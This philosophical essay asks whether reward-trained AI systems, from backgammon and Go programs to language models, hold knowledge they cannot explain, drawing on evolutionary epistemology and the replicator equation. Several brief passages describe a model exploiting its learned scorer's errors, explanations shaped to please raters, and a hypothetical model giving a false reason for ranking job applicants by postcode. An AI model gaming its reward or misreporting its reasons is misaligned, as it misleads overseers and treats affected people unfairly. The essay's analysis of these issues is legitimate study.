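# Whether reward-trained AI systems have knowledge they cannot explain

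## Reward training and the question it raises

Reward training, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning, adjusts a computer program according to the results of its actions. The program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm then makes behaviour that earned a higher score more likely. Nobody has to spell out what good behaviour is, and the procedure doesn't require the finished program to contain a description of it. The program may therefore do its task very well and still be unable to say how or why. Whether what it has learned counts as knowledge is a philosophical question, and partly an experimental one.

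Backgammon provides an early, well-documented case. The players roll dice and race their checkers around the board in opposite directions, and a checker standing alone can be hit and sent back to the far end. For about thirty years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to "slot", moving a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. The opponent could easily hit it there, but if the opponent missed, it soon developed into a strong position. TD-Gammon, a program built by Tesauro that learned by playing against itself, gave a higher score to using the 1 to move one of the two rearmost checkers instead. Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) reports that a magazine printed the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the move and did well with it, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from tournaments.

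The program estimated the expected outcome of every position that a legal move could lead to, and it played the move with the highest estimate. That number was all it produced in favour of the move, and no part of the program contains a statement of what is wrong with the slot.

The strong versions of TD-Gammon learned from wins and losses, but they also received hand-designed descriptions of the position, which encoded ideas that experts considered important. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero provided a cleaner case in 2017, because it took in only the stones on the board and began with random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that by the end of its training, the program favoured corner sequences that Go players had never seen.

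### Weights, policies and one round of training

Both programs use a neural network at their core, a calculation that turns numbers describing the position into other numbers. The network consists of many small units. Each unit in TD-Gammon multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 and passes the result on. Changing the weights changes the output for the same position, and whatever the network has learned is stored in them.

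Older game programs also put a number on each position, using an evaluation function combined with a search that looked ahead, as Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play*. But people chose what went into the score. The version of the chess program Stockfish that won the 2016 computer championship added up separate entries for features such as material, mobility, king safety and pawn structure, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) list in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A programmer could look up which entry had made one position score higher than another. A trained network has no such labelled entries. As the philosopher Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, single weights generally do not match single rules, because the network spreads what it has learned across many weights.

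A policy is the rule, stored in the weights, that sets how likely each action is in each situation. AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The reward is the score, a single number.

1. The program acts. In each position of a game against itself, it runs a search that explores possible continuations, with the network pointing to the promising ones. How often the search visited each move determines a new set of move probabilities, usually better than the network's own, and the program draws its move from these.
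2. The rules of Go settle who won. Every position in the game then receives a mark $z$, which is $+1$ if the player to move there went on to win and $-1$ if that player lost.
3. An algorithm makes small changes to the weights, in whatever direction reduces this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the network's estimate of the result, so $(z-v)^2$ shrinks as the estimate approaches the actual result $z$. The middle term shrinks as the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ approach the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ from growing large, and $c$ sets how strongly it does so. The next games use the new weights, and the cycle repeats. In this process, called self-play, the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner. A first run of about three days took 4.9 million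 games.

The reward indicates only who won, and a player can win despite making bad moves. Reward training therefore has a persistent problem, which is how to divide credit among the many actions that led to one result. TD-Gammon's training addressed this problem by correcting the network at every move, adjusting each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the actual result. AlphaGo Zero's training relies on search and a very large number of games. Neither procedure includes reasons of the kind a teacher might give.

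### Language models

The other systems at issue are language models, the programs behind chatbots. They are first trained to predict the next word in a stretch of text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts the weights to make the word that came next in the text more probable. By predicting one word after another, the network can produce sentences and whole essays. This first stage is not reward training, because the text supplies the right answer at each step. A reward indicates only how good the output was, without showing what a better one would have been.

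Reward training comes afterwards, and the language model is now the policy. Its situation is the user's prompt together with the text produced so far, and its action is the next word. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the aim in one line:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize the average reward $r$ for the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to prompts $x$.

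The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check. With ratings, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction serves as the score, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes as a way to reflect human preferences without asking a person every time. With a check, a short program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and returns 1 or 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on such training, favours checks wherever a task permits them, because a learned scorer is an approximation and the model being trained can exploit its errors. Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer that a program could check, so developers often use both. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the training of DeepSeek-R1,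 a model built for step-by-step reasoning, used rule-based scores first and added preference scores for helpfulness and safety in a later stage.

Unlike a game-playing system, a language model can produce a sentence that begins "I chose this because". The same policy produces both the answer and this explanation. If training scores only the final answer, the explanation is not scored. If human raters score the whole reply, training favours explanations that look good to them, and they usually cannot see what happened inside the network. Neither method rewards an explanation for accurately describing how the system reached its answer.

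### Behaving well and knowing

Reward training gives a system a set of dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not that tendency is stated anywhere. A glass is fragile even when nothing touches it, and TD-Gammon was disposed to move a rear checker after a 4-1 even between games. A disposition therefore covers what a system would do in cases that have not come up, as well as what it has already done.

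Repeated trials can support the claim that a system behaves well. Saying that it knows something is a stronger claim, although philosophers disagree about how much stronger. Budding retells a case in which an image classifier correctly labelled pictures of horses, and tests revealed nothing wrong until researchers noticed that every horse picture in the collection carried a watermark. The classifier had been responding to the watermark, so hardly anyone would say that it knew how to recognise a horse, even though its answers were right.

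Good behaviour also doesn't show which rule a system follows. Budding imagines a network that sorts cats from dogs without error. Its behaviour fits equally well with the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils. Testing it on a dog with slitted pupils would show which of the two rules describes its behaviour, but not what inside the network causes that behaviour.

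What knowledge requires beyond good behaviour is debatable. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, adds only generalisation. A system knows a domain if a mechanism of fixed size keeps producing correct and independent answers as the domain grows without limit. If the system's description must grow along with its answers, it has only memorised them. By this definition, a multiplication procedure knows multiplication but a printed table does not, and the ability to explain is not required. Anyone who thinks knowledge requires reasons will find this far too generous. The dispute is partly about the word "knowledge", but it also affects what people may do with a system's output, because a person who acts on one answer usually wants some reason to trust the next.

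### Four senses of "cannot explain"

*AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a blog post from the REINS research project at Utrecht University, makes an early form of the complaint: "It beats us in Go, but it has no idea how it does it." The post contrasts this with human knowledge of Go, which players discuss and write down. But a system can fail to explain itself in different ways, and the complaint doesn't distinguish between some of them.

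1. *No means of reporting.* AlphaGo Zero gives out move probabilities and an estimate of winning, and neither has room for a reason.
2. *Wrong report.* A language model that ranks job applicants attributes its ranking to their experience, when in fact their postcodes drove it.
3. *Unused ability to report.* A language model that would correctly describe its method for a puzzle, if someone asked, prints only the solution.
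4. *Missing concepts.* A network's estimate of a Go position turns on a pattern of stones for which no player has a word or even an idea.

These failures call for different remedies. An engineer could add a text output to a Go program to let it report, but that would help little if the program lacked the relevant concepts. A system that can report but doesn't may need only a better question, unless training has rewarded silence. Wrong reports are the hardest to deal with because they can look just like right ones. The failures can also combine. A language model with no concept for what drives its choice may still write a fluent paragraph about it using concepts it does have.

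People may later develop the concepts they now lack. Budding observes that whether anyone can describe a structure inside a network depends partly on the vocabulary available. A specialised scientific vocabulary may be able to describe structures that everyday words cannot.

### How a move came about and why it is right

"Explain" is also ambiguous between saying how a result came about and giving reasons why it is right. A complete explanation of one kind may not provide the other at all.

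AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by the same kind of self-play. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues illustrate its search for White's thirtieth move in a game against Stockfish. At stages from a hundred to a million simulated continuations, they show the ten most visited positions, how often the search visited each one, and the value the network gave it. The search considered pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushed a pawn to d5. This record describes how AlphaZero chose the move in more detail than any grandmaster could give of her own thinking, but it doesn't explain what the pawn does on d5.

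Human players, by contrast, tend to offer reasons why a play is right. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used the last two to move a pair of checkers from his 11 point to his 7 point, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon, given the position later, moved a pair from the 21 point to the 17 point instead. Tesauro explains that traditional thinking opposed this because the 21 point makes a better defensive foothold than the 17 point, and the 7 point blocks the opponent better than the 11 point. These reasons are about features of the position, and other players can apply them to other positions or dispute them, but they don't describe what went on in Sylvester's brain.

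They also seem to have been mistaken. TD-Gammon played out both options thousands of times with different dice, a procedure called a rollout, and its own choice came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. The program was evaluating its own choice, although Tesauro reports that experts had come to trust rollouts even from much weaker programs. A rollout is evidence that a play is right but doesn't explain why. Experts had to draw the general lesson themselves that the 17 point is a better foothold than most of them had realised.

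Explaining how a system works can show why it succeeds without justifying any particular choice. TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while master play often depends on much smaller differences. Tesauro's explanation is that the positions a player can choose between after a given roll are very similar, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and still ranks them correctly. This explains why the network plays well, but no player could cite it to defend a particular move.

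The question of whether reward-trained systems have knowledge they cannot explain is really several questions. The first is whether selective retention, the keeping of variants that do better, can produce knowledge as inference from evidence does, and which of the two reward training resembles. The second is what a learned disposition is about, and therefore what would make it mistaken rather than just unsuccessful. The third is whether a disposition with no reasons behind it can count as knowledge, and if so, whether it is knowledge that something is the case, know-how, or the tacit kind that guides performance without words. The remaining questions need experiments: how closely a language model's reports about itself match what it does, what other people can recover from a system whose own report is absent or wrong, and how much an auditor may conclude about a system that cannot explain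 itself.

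## Selective retention and induction as two ways of gaining knowledge

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell proposed that every gain in knowledge, from a microbe's to a physicist's, comes about in the same way. His last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997), reprints the core of the proposal, which sets three conditions: a mechanism that introduces variation, a consistent process of selection, and a mechanism that preserves and reproduces the selected variations.

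*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) retells Campbell's simplest example, which is a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. When something blocks its path, the paramecium tries other directions until it finds one that is open, and it keeps to that one until it meets the next obstacle. The directions are the variants, the obstacle is the test, and keeping to the open direction is the retention. This process involves no heredity, so the scheme is broader than biological evolution, in which the same three conditions take the form of mutation, survival and heredity.

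Campbell also argued that knowledge could not grow in any other way. If an organism comes to fit its surroundings better because it anticipated what would work, it was using knowledge it already had and gained none. To gain knowledge, it must explore beyond what it can foresee, and the attempts that succeed are initially based on no more knowledge than the ones that fail.

This argument comes close to defining a gain in knowledge as whatever foresight could not supply. Gary Cziko defends Campbell's view in *Without Miracles* (1995), but he concedes in the chapter *Universal Selection Theory* that one can state the theory so that it is true by definition. He replies that Campbell also made a bolder claim, which could be false, that all "inductive achievements" depend on blind variation and selective retention. Campbell used that phrase for any knowledge that one could not deduce from earlier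 knowledge, so it does not commit him to induction as a method.

The history of biology gives the bolder claim some support. A passage in another of Cziko's chapters, *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, lists cases in which biologists first thought that the environment instructs the organism and later found that it selects. For example, they once believed that an invading substance shaped the antibodies against it, but the body already makes a great variety of antibodies and multiplies those that fit. The passage leaves open whether learning in the brain also works by selection, and evidence from immunology can't settle that question.

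### Blind does not mean random

Critics and supporters of Campbell have often confused blindness with randomness. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (Simonton, 2015) separates the two with the example of a radar beam that sweeps the sky along a fixed path. The sweep is not random, but it is blind because its path does not depend on where the aircraft are.

Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three things that "blind" might mean. Variation is *random* if every variant is equally likely. Evolution doesn't require this, since ultraviolet light raises mutation rates and some mutations are more common than their reverse. Variation is *undirected* if a variant's usefulness has no influence on its chance of arising. Suppose a gene has two forms, $A$ and $a$, where $u$ is the probability that $A$ mutates into $a$, $v$ is the probability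 of the reverse, and $w$ is the fitness of each form. Mutation towards $a$ is directed only if

$$u > v \quad \text{because} \quad w(a) > w(A).$$

The inequality on the left could hold for chemical reasons unrelated to fitness, and mutation would then still be undirected. Finally, variation is *unjustified* if nobody knows in advance whether the variant is worthwhile. Campbell adopted this last meaning in 1974, after complaints that he had been unclear.

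The search for a new drug shows how much these meanings differ. A chemist tries compounds that resemble drugs that already work, so her choices are neither random nor undirected, but she doesn't know whether any of them will help until the trial is over. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, therefore describes each idea by three separate quantities: how likely a person was to produce it, how useful it proved, and how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness.

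### How earlier selection guides later trials

Most animals don't try every direction, because they can see which ones are blocked before they move. Campbell called such processes shortcuts and argued that they contain knowledge gained earlier through blind variation and selection. Natural selection produced the eye, for example, which now helps animals avoid collisions. He added that shortcuts also involve some blind variation at another level. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, calls this kind of stored knowledge a "vicarious selector", because it tests trials inside the organism before the environment can. A selector can itself vary and undergo selection by another, which produces Campbell's nested hierarchy.

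On this view, thinking is trial and error carried out in the brain. Cziko's chapter *The Development and Functioning of Thought* describes experiments that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler ran between 1913 and 1920, in which animals had to move away from something they wanted in order to get round a barrier. Chickens rushed about and succeeded only when they happened on a spot from which they could see the way round. Chimpanzees often paused and then carried out the solution in one smooth run, which Köhler called insight. Cziko suggests that the brain produces one way of seeing the situation after another until it recognises one that solves the problem. Earlier knowledge limits what it produces but can't pick out the solution, or there would have been no problem to solve. This could explain why the chimpanzees paused, though Köhler could observe only the pause itself.

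Campbell applied the same idea to the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program associated with Herbert Simon. One of its heuristics was to keep any change that made a formula more similar to the target formula. This greatly reduced the search but ruled out proofs that first lead away from the goal, just as a chicken that only moved closer to its food would fail Köhler's task.

Nielson took Campbell to mean that such a heuristic is itself blind, because it may fail. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post replying to him, points out that Campbell then contrasts applying what is already known with blindly generating alternatives. On this reading, only the search within the space the heuristic leaves open would be blind. That is the better reading, and it sensibly credits earlier learning with narrowing the search and the new trials with finding the proof.

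Campbell at first counted as knowledge any stored programme that adapts an organism to its surroundings, including programmes in its genes. By 1995 he thought this put a needless obstacle between him and philosophers, and he limited the word to processes that substitute for life-and-death selection. These still included trial-and-error learning, along with vision, thought and language.

### Induction and Hume's problem

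Induction starts from observed cases and treats them as evidence for a general belief or a prediction. Someone who has seen a thousand swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Vaden Masrani, who works on machine learning, sets out the logical difficulty in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*. Let $G$ be the general law and $E$ the collected observations. Then

$$G \vdash E \qquad \text{but} \qquad E \nvdash G,$$

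where $\vdash$ means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well. No number of white swans rules out a black one.

Masrani thinks the only problem with induction is that inductive arguments don't prove their conclusions, and he finds this harmless. If Susan has often been late for work, it is reasonable to expect her to be late today, and nobody claims that this follows with logical necessity. But the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume also considered this weaker kind of argument. It assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. The support for that assumption is that it has held so far, which is another inductive argument, so the reasoning is circular even if we don't demand proof.

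Statistical generalisation uses a random sample to estimate what proportion of swans are white, rather than to establish a law that all swans are. Nielson and Elton accept that this kind of induction is useful, although they deny that scientists arrive at explanatory theories by generalising from cases. They also show how it can go wrong. A random sample of European swans in the sixteenth century would have been entirely white, because the black ones lived in Australia. Someone first had to suspect that location mattered, because nothing in the sample would have revealed it.

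The philosopher Karl Popper concluded that science doesn't need induction. Scientists start with a problem, guess at a solution, deduce what they should observe if the guess is right, and try to prove it wrong. A single black swan refutes the law that all swans are white, even though a thousand white ones couldn't establish it. Nielson and Elton give the example of Mercury, whose orbit did not quite match Newton's physics. That one mismatch was enough to pose the problem, and astronomers didn't need to generalise from thousands of such orbits. Einstein proposed a new theory, and Arthur Eddington tested it against Newton's by measuring stars near the eclipsed sun. Popper saw this process of guessing and testing as Darwinian, and he later endorsed Campbell's extension of it to all knowledge.

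Campbell illustrates the contrast with a New England fruit tree, which times its yearly cycle to the seasons. A person could work out a good timing by averaging weather records. The tree's ancestors had no records, but they inherited slightly different timing rules, perhaps based only on temperature at first and later also on the amount of daylight. Late frosts and missed warm springs eliminated the trees whose rules timed the cycle badly. Both methods might arrive at the same week in May, but only the person would still have the records used to choose it.

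### Rules and reach

The psychologist B. F. Skinner made a similar distinction within human behaviour. He called behaviour *contingency-shaped* if the consequences of earlier actions had formed it, and *rule-governed* if it followed a verbal description of what leads to what. Suppose the fourth stair in a house creaks. The owner has stepped on it so often that she now skips it without thinking, and she might have to walk up the stairs to tell you which one it is. A guest who has read a note about the fourth stair skips it on his first night. He can pass the note on, but he will also keep skipping that stair even if the note is wrong.

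One creature can have both kinds of behaviour as well as instincts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures into types, including Darwinian creatures, which natural selection shapes, and Skinnerian creatures, which also learn from the results of their actions. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, prefers to nest these types, so that a Skinnerian creature is still Darwinian.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch contrasts the knowledge in genes with explanatory knowledge, or knowledge of why something works. Explanatory knowledge can have *reach*, meaning it can solve problems beyond the ones that prompted it. The fruit tree's timing suits places with seasons like New England's, while the theory that seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis also explains the opposite seasons in Argentina and applies to other planets with tilted axes.

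Deutsch's distinction differs from the one between selection and induction. He follows Popper in holding that explanations arise by guesswork and criticism, which is a form of variation and selection. Selection can therefore produce either a blind habit or a theory with enormous reach, depending on what it selects among. A statistical average comes from induction, and Nielson and Elton, borrowing Deutsch's term, say that such models have no reach beyond the sampled domain.

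### Criteria for comparing the two

Four examples make the comparison easier. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. A cat shut in a puzzle box struggles until some movement opens the door, and it gets out faster over repeated trials. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have traditionally boiled maize with mineral lime or wood ash. The fourth example is Newton's law of gravitation.

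| | Instinct: the turtle | Habit: the cat | Craft: maize and lime | Law: gravitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | The cat's movements | Recipes | Proposed theories |
| What the test measures | Survival and offspring | Escape from the box | Taste, texture, health and custom | Agreement with observations |
| What is kept | Genes behind the response | A tendency to repeat the movement | The recipe | The stated law and the record of its tests |
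| Whether evidence or a reason is represented | Neither | Neither, so far as the behaviour shows | A reason for the texture, none for the health benefit | Evidence, and a reason for many narrower laws |
| How far it extends | To beaches where the sea is brightest; street lamps draw hatchlings inland | To similar boxes | To other maize | To tides, planets and cannonballs, with a small error for Mercury |

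The maize recipe separates Skinner's distinction from Deutsch's. An apprentice can follow it without any experience of what happens otherwise, so her behaviour is rule-governed. But the rule doesn't include the most important reason for treating maize with lime, which is that it releases niacin, a vitamin people otherwise absorb poorly from maize. A lack of niacin causes pellagra. Cooks used lime for other reasons, because it loosens the hulls and makes a better dough. When Europeans adopted maize without the lime, many of the poor who ate little else developed pellagra.

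The most important row in the table is what the test measures, because surviving a test shows fitness only for what it measures. Campbell came to stress this point about science. His relatives' churches in Appalachia also varied, competed, split and multiplied, and he saw that the evolutionary model fitted them as well as physics. Scientific communities select beliefs partly for reasons unrelated to truth, such as keeping members loyal and finding them jobs. He concluded that a history of selection supports a belief only to the extent that the way the world is plausibly influenced which beliefs were selected.

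### Whether guided variation is still selection

Scientists don't produce hypotheses at random, and critics of Campbell have argued that his comparison with evolution therefore fails. Kronfeldner treats the separation between variation and selection as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the factors that produce variants are wholly separate from the factors that select them, as biologists believe they are in genetic mutation. At the other, as in Lamarck's theory of evolution, the environment directly causes the right change, so no selection is needed. Anything in between still needs a sorting process, so a process with partly guided variation can count as selection in a wide sense, although the variation isn't blind in the biologist's sense.

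Campbell's defenders answer that the guidance itself came from earlier blind trials. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* postulates that one must be able to explain every case of guidance in this way. This remains an assumption, since nobody has traced more than a few cases. Even if the history is correct, it doesn't make the present trial blind, just as a woman who chooses her crops well because her grandfather once made a lucky guess isn't guessing herself.

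Kronfeldner's comparison with developmental constraints is more useful. A species that has evolved half a wing is unlikely to grow an arm in its place. Here past selection limits which variants can appear, whereas directed variation would be a response to the conditions that are selecting now. So when trials lean in one direction, one can ask whether the bias comes from earlier results or from the test the trials are about to face.

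### Whether the idea of selection becomes empty

Nielson and Elton drop the word "blind". Their definition covers any process that starts with a problem, creates possible solutions by any means, measures how well they do, keeps the better ones over time, and repeats. They apply it to every search algorithm, including programs that look for the shortest route on a map or search through possible chess moves. They also include gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their weights.

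So broad a definition needs something that falls outside it. Their example was the naive Bayes classifier, which might sort e-mail into spam and ordinary mail after counting how often each word occurs in each class. Masrani replied that this fits as well. For an e-mail with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the classifier chooses

$$\hat{y} = \underset{k}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(C_k)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid C_k).$$

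Here $p(C_k)$ is how common class $C_k$ is, and each $p(x_i \mid C_k)$ is how common a feature is within that class. The program computes a score for each class in turn and keeps the class with the highest score. Each class is a conjecture and each score is a test, so the classifier meets the definition. Masrani also objected that Nielson and Elton call any improvement of variants "knowledge-creation", which makes it true by definition that their algorithms create knowledge.

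Nielson answered that he had been looking for a counterexample to Campbell's theory, and that Masrani had mistaken him for its advocate. He gave up naive Bayes as a counterexample but kept line fitting. A computer can fit a straight line to data by solving the normal equations, without trying out candidate lines. If the fitted line is an inductive achievement, then selection isn't the only way to reach one. Elton accepted all of Masrani's criticisms and called the framework too "meta" to yield anything interesting yet.

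Masrani is right that the definition is too wide, but his own example suggests how to narrow it. His loop runs when the classifier sorts a single e-mail, and it doesn't change the classifier. The classifier learned word frequencies by counting, without trying or rejecting anything. One could therefore require that the process keep something for later use, and that the test bring in information the system didn't already have. The paramecium meets both conditions, although it keeps what it found only until the next obstacle. The route-finder does not, because it only works out what its map already implies. Under these requirements, naive Bayes and the normal equations count as induction.

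Campbell's defenders could still say that people found these statistical methods by trial and error, and Nielson and Elton themselves note that statisticians choose their models this way. But that is how people arrived at the method. The computer that solves the equations still fits its line without selection.

### Whether induction survives Popper

Popper thought that an inductive machine was possible. In a passage that Masrani quotes, he imagines steel and brass balls of various colours rolling out of a pipe, one each second. The balls follow laws chosen by the machine's builder, for instance that steel balls always come in threes. A machine with detectors and counters could find such regularities if it were adjusted in advance to the right kind of law. It succeeds because its builder made a world in which simple induction works. But Popper denied that anyone could find out by induction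 whether the conditions are right for using it. Even his machine isn't purely inductive, since he describes it as forming and eliminating hypotheses as well as counting.

Induction works under suitable conditions, but nothing guarantees that those conditions hold. Selective retention also depends on such conditions. Campbell admits that adaptation relies on strong assumptions about the regularity of nature, and that the environment an organism fits is always a past one. If the climate shifts, the tree that once avoided the frost may blossom during it. Popper's surviving theories have the same limitation. The tests they have survived are all in the past, so an engineer who builds a bridge with one of them is relying on the future to be similar.

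Campbell sided with the sceptics and denied that a history of selection could justify a belief by itself. In practice, induction and selection differ in what other people can check. A critic who has a statistical estimate and its records can ask where the swans were counted and go to look in Australia. Nobody can tell from a fruit tree which frosts shaped its timing, and anyone who wants to know where that timing will fail has to study the tree or plant it somewhere else.

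## Whether reward training is selection, induction or both

Selective retention and induction seem to be very different ways of learning, but in their simplest mathematical forms they are the same calculation:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{score}}{\text{average score}}$$

In biology this is the discrete replicator equation. Type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of a population, and $w_i$ is its fitness, the average number of descendants that each member leaves. Its share in the next generation is

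$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \sum_k x_k w_k,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average fitness of the population. In statistics it is Bayes' rule, the usual formal model of learning from evidence:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = P(H_i)\,\frac{P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(E) = \sum_k P(H_k)\,P(E \mid H_k).$$

$P(H_i)$ is the probability of hypothesis $H_i$ before seeing the evidence $E$, and $P(H_i \mid E)$ is its probability afterwards. The score $P(E \mid H_i)$ is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and $P(E)$ is the average of these scores. Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), noticed the match independently.

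Suppose a program can play three openings in a board game. It uses them in 50%, 30% and 20% of its games, and wins 10%, 50% and 90% of those games, respectively. If these win rates are the scores, one round of selection works out as follows.

| Opening | Old share | Score | Share × score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

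The products add up to 0.38, which is the average score, and dividing each product by it gives the last column.

Now suppose a doctor is sure that a patient has one of three illnesses, and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A test comes back positive, as it does for 10%, 50% and 90% of people with the respective illnesses. Her new probabilities are also 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47.

The program's scores measure how often each opening won, while the doctor's measure how well each diagnosis predicted the test result. This difference matters when someone repeats the calculation. If the win rates stay the same, a second round raises the third opening's share to 0.67, and further rounds take it towards 1. The doctor needs a second test before she can multiply again, because reusing the first result would count the same evidence twice.

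Harper adds that Bayes' rule is only a special case of the replicator equation, because fitness can depend on what the rest of the population is doing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock does well only while enough others play scissors. Bayes' rule has no such dependence, since the probability of a positive test given an illness is the same however many doctors suspect that illness.

John O. Campbell (not the psychologist Donald Campbell) concludes in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) that natural selection is Bayesian inference, because any process that involves a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition. But Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out that many systems have the form of a Bayesian update without inferring anything. For example, the shares of a person's savings held in three accounts with different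 interest rates follow the same equation.

Neither version of the formula can introduce anything new. A type with a share of zero stays at zero whatever its fitness, and so does a hypothesis that starts with zero probability. Shalizi therefore describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without variation. In nature, mutation supplies new variants, but Iacovacci notes that the equation no longer matches Bayes' rule once it includes mutation. He prefers to see each mutation as a small experiment, with the parent as the control for its mutant offspring.

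### How closely training follows the equation

In reward training there is a single policy instead of a population, and its probabilities for different actions take the place of the shares. With small steps, the replicator equation becomes

$$\dot\pi(a) = \pi(a)\,[\,q(a) - v\,].$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in a given situation, and the dot stands for its rate of change. $q(a)$ is the expected reward from the action, and $v$ is the average expected reward under the current policy. Actions whose expected reward exceeds $v$ become more frequent.

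A policy gradient algorithm changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, and "fastest" depends on how one measures the size of a step. The natural policy gradient measures it by how much the action probabilities change. For a policy that stores a separate number for every action in every situation, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the resulting update as

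$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\frac{\exp(\eta\, q(a))}{z},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is again old share times score divided by average score, with $\exp(\eta\,q(a))$ as the score. In the limit of small steps it becomes the replicator equation exactly, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes.

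The plain gradient behaves differently. A network usually produces a raw number $h(a)$ for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(h(a))}{\sum_b \exp(h(b))}.$$

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare how the two methods change a logit:

$$\text{replicator: } \Delta h(a) = \eta\,[q(a) - v] \qquad \text{plain gradient: } \Delta h(a) = \eta\,\pi(a)\,[q(a) - v]$$

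The extra factor $\pi(a)$ slows the recovery of rare actions. If the policy takes an excellent action once in a thousand tries, the plain gradient raises that action's logit a thousand times more slowly than the replicator equation would.

Hennes and colleagues show the effect in matching pennies, where the learner wins a round by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, the plain-gradient learner has almost stopped playing tails and is slow to take it up again. When the researchers added a third option that always forfeits the round, the learner's shortfall against the best single choice in hindsight grew in proportion to the length of the game. For an algorithm equivalent to the discrete replicator equation, the shortfall stayed constant.

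PPO, a widely used training method, is closer to the replicator equation. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that PPO follows this equation in the limit of small steps if it is given the true value of each action. In practice, it has to estimate these values.

The replicator equation also matches training less closely in a large network, because the network uses the same weights in different situations. Rewarding one answer therefore changes its answers to other questions, including questions that never came up in training. The equation leaves out this effect, which allows the network to generalise.

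### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers who train a language model by reward often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a given prompt, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $y$ is a complete answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to it. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price of separating. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

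$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

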